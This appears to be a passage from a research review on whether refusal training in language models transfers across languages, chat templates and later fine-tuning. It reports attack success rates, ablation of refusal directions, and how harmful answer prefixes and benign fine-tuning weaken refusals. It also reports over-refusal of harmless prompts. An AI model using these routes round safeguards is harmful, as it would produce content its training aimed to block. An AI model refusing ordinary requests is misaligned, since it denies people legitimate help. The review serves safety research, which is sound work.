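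Most studies of safety training report the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. A model can look safe on this measure even if its replies are garbled or it refuses every prompt. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that gave the same refusal, word for word, to all 200 harmless test instructions.

### English training and toxic text in 17 languages

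Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported the early result in favour of transfer in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They applied DPO to six base models, using 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, written in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

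| Model | Before DPO | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

A single toxic continuation among 25 counts against a model. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, mGPT's improvement would mean that the toxic share of individual continuations fell from about 2.5% to 0.16%. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, probably because the researchers trained fewer than 2% of their parameters. The text also became somewhat less fluent, with mGPT's perplexity rising from 18.7 to 23.7.

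Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and then adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by the strength of its response:

network output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where a is a neuron's activation and w is its output vector. They trained a toxicity classifier on English text and picked the 100 output vectors most similar to its direction. Of the corresponding neurons, 36 were active on English prompts that elicit toxic text. Several of their output vectors made related words in many languages more likely at once. Lowering the activations of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After English DPO, the same neurons responded less to toxic prompts in every language.

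The benefit varied by language. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues predicted these differences using bilingual sentence retrieval, which tests whether a model's representation of a sentence is closest to that of its English translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity (r = 0.73), so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. The test needs only 200 translated prompts and no training, so it is an easy first check on whether English preference tuning is likely to carry over.

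These experiments tested text completion rather than refusal, and any mild continuation counted as a success. Training can produce mild continuations by weakening the neurons that produce toxic words, whatever the language of the prompt. Refusal requires a model to detect that a request is harmful and begin a different kind of reply. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found little transfer when models were trained to refuse malicious instructions. Their toxicity classifier also limited them to high- and mid-resource languages, so they have no results for Yoruba or Tajik.

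### Does refusal need examples in each language?

Krasnodębska and colleagues come closest to testing this with preference tuning. They used DPO to make the ablated Llama models refuse again. The training and test prompts covered the same 14 categories of crime. The table gives average attack success rates after training on different sets of languages.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
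|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The paper concludes that English data alone is not enough for safety in other languages. In the larger model, English-only training left attack success rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, but it removed 87% of harmful answers in the low-resource group. In the smaller model, English-only training gave a lower average attack success rate than training in all 12 languages (2.5% against 3.5%), with a twelfth of the data. The paper's text says that the 12-language set gave the lowest rates for both models, but its table contradicts this for the smaller one.

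The number of languages and the amount of data also rise together. In the larger model, replacing English data with data from six high-resource languages cut the rate in the low-resource group from 9.1% to 5.2%, even though the data included no examples in the low-resource languages. Comparing a model tuned on 2,889 English pairs with one tuned on 2,889 pairs spread over 12 languages would separate their effects.

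The starting point matters more for interpreting the result, because these Llama models had already been through Meta's safety training and ablation removes only one component of what it produced. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts remain just as separable in ablated models. English DPO may therefore have restored a refusal mechanism that already worked in several languages instead of teaching one from scratch, which would explain why so few examples were enough. Researchers could check this by ablating the original direction again after training. If refusals in Latvian disappeared again, DPO would have restored refusal through that direction.

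The preferred answer to every harmful prompt in this dataset is a refusal, so the attack success rate can't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

Miao and colleagues compared training on English data with training on a mixture of English data and translations. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example refusals, and updated under 1% of the parameters. The table shows average attack success rates over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

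| Model | Benchmark | Before | English data only | English and translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AdvBench, translated | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, translated | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

The two starting figures for Qwen are probably swapped, because elsewhere in the paper its rate is higher on MultiJail than on AdvBench. If so, English data cut Qwen's AdvBench rate from 15.2% to 5.9% but barely changed its MultiJail rate, from 22.8% to 23.4%. If the printed figures are correct, English data made Qwen worse on MultiJail. English data alone produced most of Gemma's improvement on both benchmarks.

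Miao and colleagues infer that safety learned in a high-resource language doesn't carry over reliably without supervision in the others. Their test on unseen languages supports a weaker claim. They left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of Gemma's training data, one at a time, and tested the model on the missing language. The average MultiJail rate still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, with a larger drop in Korean (10.2% to 1.9%) than in Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%). Examples in other non-English languages can therefore replace many of the examples in the target language, at least in Gemma. Repeating the test on Qwen, where English data failed, would be more informative.

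The training objective also matters. *MPO* (2025) uses the reward gap, a measure of how strongly a model favours the safe answer to a prompt over the harmful one. DPO widens this gap on each training pair separately, while MPO trains the model to match its gap in other languages to the gap in its dominant language. Miao and colleagues included both methods in their comparison and reported these MultiJail rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

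| Training | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

On MultiJail, DPO removed 84% of harmful answers in Chinese but only 2% in Swahili. On translated AdvBench prompts, however, it cut the rate of harmful answers in Swahili from 48.6% to 18.2%, so the language alone doesn't explain the failure on MultiJail. The AdvBench prompts may be closer to the training examples.

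### Newer models in 60 languages

Training experiments show the effect of a particular dataset. To examine the result of developers' whole training process, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026, *How I Aligned Your Model*) tested eight open models on 200 English prompts from HarmBench and on versions of them in other languages. They also wrote harmless counterparts that keep a harmful prompt's phrasing but change what it asks about. The table shows six of the eight models.

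| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Harmless counterparts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

On average, two of these models give almost no harmful answers in any language group, a large change from the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models of 2024 that most studies of directions use. Olmo is also recent and has a perfect English score, but it still has the old gap between English and other languages. These averages cover dozens of languages and may hide poor results in a few.

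Llama was safer after translation than before, which is a reason to treat the comparison with caution. The translated prompts differ from the originals in wording and details as well as language. The refusal rates on harmless prompts are probably too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Still, GPT-OSS-20B refuses about nine times as many of these prompts as Qwen3.5 at the same attack success rate.

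Models like Qwen3.5 would allow a much better test of ablation in low-resource languages. Ivanova had only 69 refusals to remove in Bashkir, because Qwen2.5-14B answered nearly all the other prompts. If a newer model's low attack success rate reflects real refusals rather than failed answers, there would be hundreds of refusals to remove, and enough refused prompts to compute a refusal direction from prompts in the language itself.

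### Harms outside the safety data

To test whether refusal training extends to new kinds of harm, researchers would leave a category out of the training data and then measure refusal on it. Krasnodębska and colleagues used the same categories for training and testing, so their results don't show whether it does. The closest evidence comes from models that stop refusing some requests during later fine-tuning.

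Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no harmful content. Afterwards, under a basic chat template, the model gave harmful answers to 0.3% of AdvBench prompts but to 11% of prompts in DirectHarm4, a set the researchers wrote. DirectHarm4 covers four categories of harm that often get harmful answers from fine-tuned models, so the gap is partly a result of how they chose the prompts. If all categories shared one refusal mechanism, those whose prompts lie closest to the refusal threshold would lose refusals first, so uneven losses of refusal don't imply a separate mechanism for each category.

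When Lyu and colleagues mixed 2,483 harmful prompts with safe responses into the maths data, the rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm4 fell from 11% to 0.25%. On 100 prompts that begin like a maths problem and end with a harmful request, the rate fell only from 22% to 14%, compared with 4% for the original model. All 100 prompts end in versions of the same AdvBench request, so they test a new form of prompt rather than a new category of harm. Refusal training is generally sensitive to wording, so a test of new categories has to keep the wording similar to measure the effect of category.

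Refusal training may also miss harms tied to a particular place. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general details in translated prompts with local ones, such as organisations or historical events from the country concerned. They report that these prompts exposed failures that translation alone missed. On average, though, the localised HarmBench prompts had a lower attack success rate than the translated ones in seven of the eight models. The exception was Apertus 8B, with 12.2% for localised prompts and 10.1% for translated ones. The two sets don't match exactly, because the researchers kept a localised prompt only where a local detail fitted, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

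The transfer ratio proposed for directions could also be applied to training. For privacy, it would be the increase in privacy refusals after training on every other category, divided by the increase after training on all categories. Both runs would need the same number of training pairs. Harmless privacy questions would show whether the model had merely learned to avoid the subject. In the model trained on all categories, ablating a direction computed from the other categories would show whether privacy refusals depend on the component that those categories share.

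### Fine-tuning in one template and testing in another

Lyu and colleagues designed their experiments mainly to study templates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the maths problems under several templates and tested each model under all of them. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4 for three templates, all of which use the model's normal chat markers. One adds the introductory wording from Alpaca, and another adds a safety prompt that Meta recommends.

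| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with chat markers only | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Chat markers only | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

Under every test template, the model with the highest attack success rate is the one fine-tuned with that template. The maths problems used for fine-tuning contain nothing about refusing, yet training on them weakens refusal mainly in the template they were presented in. Including the safety prompt in fine-tuning removes most of its protective effect, so Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving it out during fine-tuning and adding it afterwards. This cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 1.1%, but also lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 33.5% to 30.0%. The same change lowered GPT-3.5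 Turbo's attack success rate from 27.0% to 4.5%.

The pattern is less regular with other training data. After fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a broad instruction dataset, the model's rate under the Alpaca wording was between 42% and 46%, whichever of the three templates the researchers had used. Changing the template therefore does not guarantee safety, and most of the protection comes from adding the safety prompt at the end.

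These models are old, but the problem persists. *Safety Offset Learning* studies the loss of refusals in more recent models after harmless fine-tuning. Its experiments vary how likely the original model was to refuse the training instructions and whether the target responses answer or refuse them.

Fine-tuning could weaken refusal by damaging the model's recognition of harm or the link from recognition to refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) supports the second explanation for three models that write code. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the models gave harmful answers to 97% to 98% of test prompts, but classifiers trained on their late-layer activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.97. Zhao and colleagues found much the same in chat models. However, the code study trained a new classifier for each version of a model, so it shows that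 the information survived, but not whether a direction from the original model would still detect it or restore refusal.

Nobody has combined the two kinds of experiment. Researchers could take a direction from the original Llama-2 model and measure projections onto it in each fine-tuned model under each template. If harmful prompts had lower projections only under the template used in fine-tuning, the damage would be before the point where the direction is read. If the projections were unchanged, the damage would be in the later layers or in the refusal threshold.

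### A few tokens deep

Safety training can also depend on the format of the response itself. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that the training of chat models mostly changes how a response begins. The probability of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is a product,

π(h|x) = π(first token|x) × π(rest of h|x, first token)

so training can make it tiny by lowering the first factor alone. A model with a first factor of 0.001 and a second factor of 0.9 almost never gives the harmful answer, but it is very likely to finish one that has already begun.

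To see which token positions training had affected most, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base models along a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. They also made base models begin every response with "I apologize, but I cannot", which reduced the share of harmful responses from 69% to 2% in Llama 2 7B and from 85% to 1% in Gemma 7B. A refusal opening is therefore nearly enough to make a base model look safe. Conversely, when a response already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

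They then trained the chat model on 256 harmful prompts, paired with responses that often begin a harmful answer and then refuse. This lowered the rate from 42% to 2.8%, and from 57% to 4.5% when 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place. The model's general quality hardly changed, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%, but the study doesn't report how often it refused harmless prompts.

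A related method protects the opening tokens when a user fine-tunes a model. It multiplies the usual training signal at token t by

w = 2σ(β_t [log π₀(token) − log π(token)])

where π₀ is the original chat model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was. Suppose that a token has become three times as likely. With β = 2, the value for tokens two to five, the weight is 0.2, so further change almost stops. With β = 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, it is 0.95. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the weights, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good.

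This account fits Leong and colleagues' evidence that chat models rely on the template's closing tokens. Their directions from those tokens also worked far into the response. The model therefore seems to represent the harm even past the point where ordinary safety training makes it refuse, and adding a direction there can make it refuse.

Shallow training might also contribute to the gap between languages. If English examples mainly make openings such as "I cannot" more likely, they may do little to make Swahili refusal openings more likely. Llama-3.1-8B often seems to begin its Yoruba refusals in English, as this explanation would predict. Qi and colleagues tested only English, so measuring the same token-by-token differences between chat and base models on Swahili answers would test the explanation more directly.

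### Short refusals or reasoned ones?

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reasoning trace for teaching refusal to three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. One training set pairs harmful prompts with a short, fixed trace and an immediate refusal. The other uses long traces that reason about the request before refusing. Each set has 1,000 examples, and the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, and accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

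| Model | Safety data | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | none | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| s1.1 | short refusals | 0.8% | 35.4% |
| s1.1 | reasoned | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | none | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | short refusals | 6.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | reasoned | 42.1% | 54.6% |
| LIMO | none | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| LIMO | short refusals | 1.2% | 34.9% |
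| LIMO | reasoned | 30.5% | 41.4% |

The three models come from the same Qwen chat model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts and scored 40.4% on GPQA. Training on reasoning therefore weakened its refusals, as Yong and Bach also found in a smaller version of s1.1. Training on short refusals restored them almost completely but removed most or all of the gain in reasoning. The average accuracy of s1.1 on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%.

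Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but much of the loss may come from the training set. A model that sees 1,000 examples with the same brief trace, and none that require thought, may learn to stop thinking early. It may also refuse some of the test questions, but we can't tell without a refusal rate on harmless prompts. Mixing ordinary reasoning problems into the safety data would show how much of the loss is avoidable. The reasoned data isn't a reliable alternative, since it made LIMO worse on both measures.

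The two kinds of training should affect a model's internals differently, although nobody has compared them. After training on a fixed opening, the decision to refuse probably forms before the reasoning begins, and a direction from the end of the prompt should control it. After training on long, varied reasoning, more of the decision may depend on what the model writes. The small distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B already differ in this way, since outcomes settle early in the distilled models and gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

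GPT-OSS-20B, which applies written safety policies in its reasoning trace, also shows that a model can reason about safety and still refuse dependably. Neuwinger and colleagues measured attack success rates of at most 0.5% on both their English and translated prompts. But the model also refused 32% of the harmless counterparts on one set of prompts and 45% on the other.

Refusal may be becoming a less useful measure for such models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give safe completions. The newer training is based on whether the answer is safe, rather than whether the request should be answered or refused. A model can then respond to a harmful prompt with general information or a safer alternative. Counting refusals would classify that response as compliance, and ablating a refusal direction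 might lower the count without making the answers any more harmful. Studies of directions in these models therefore need to score the content of the answers in every language they test.
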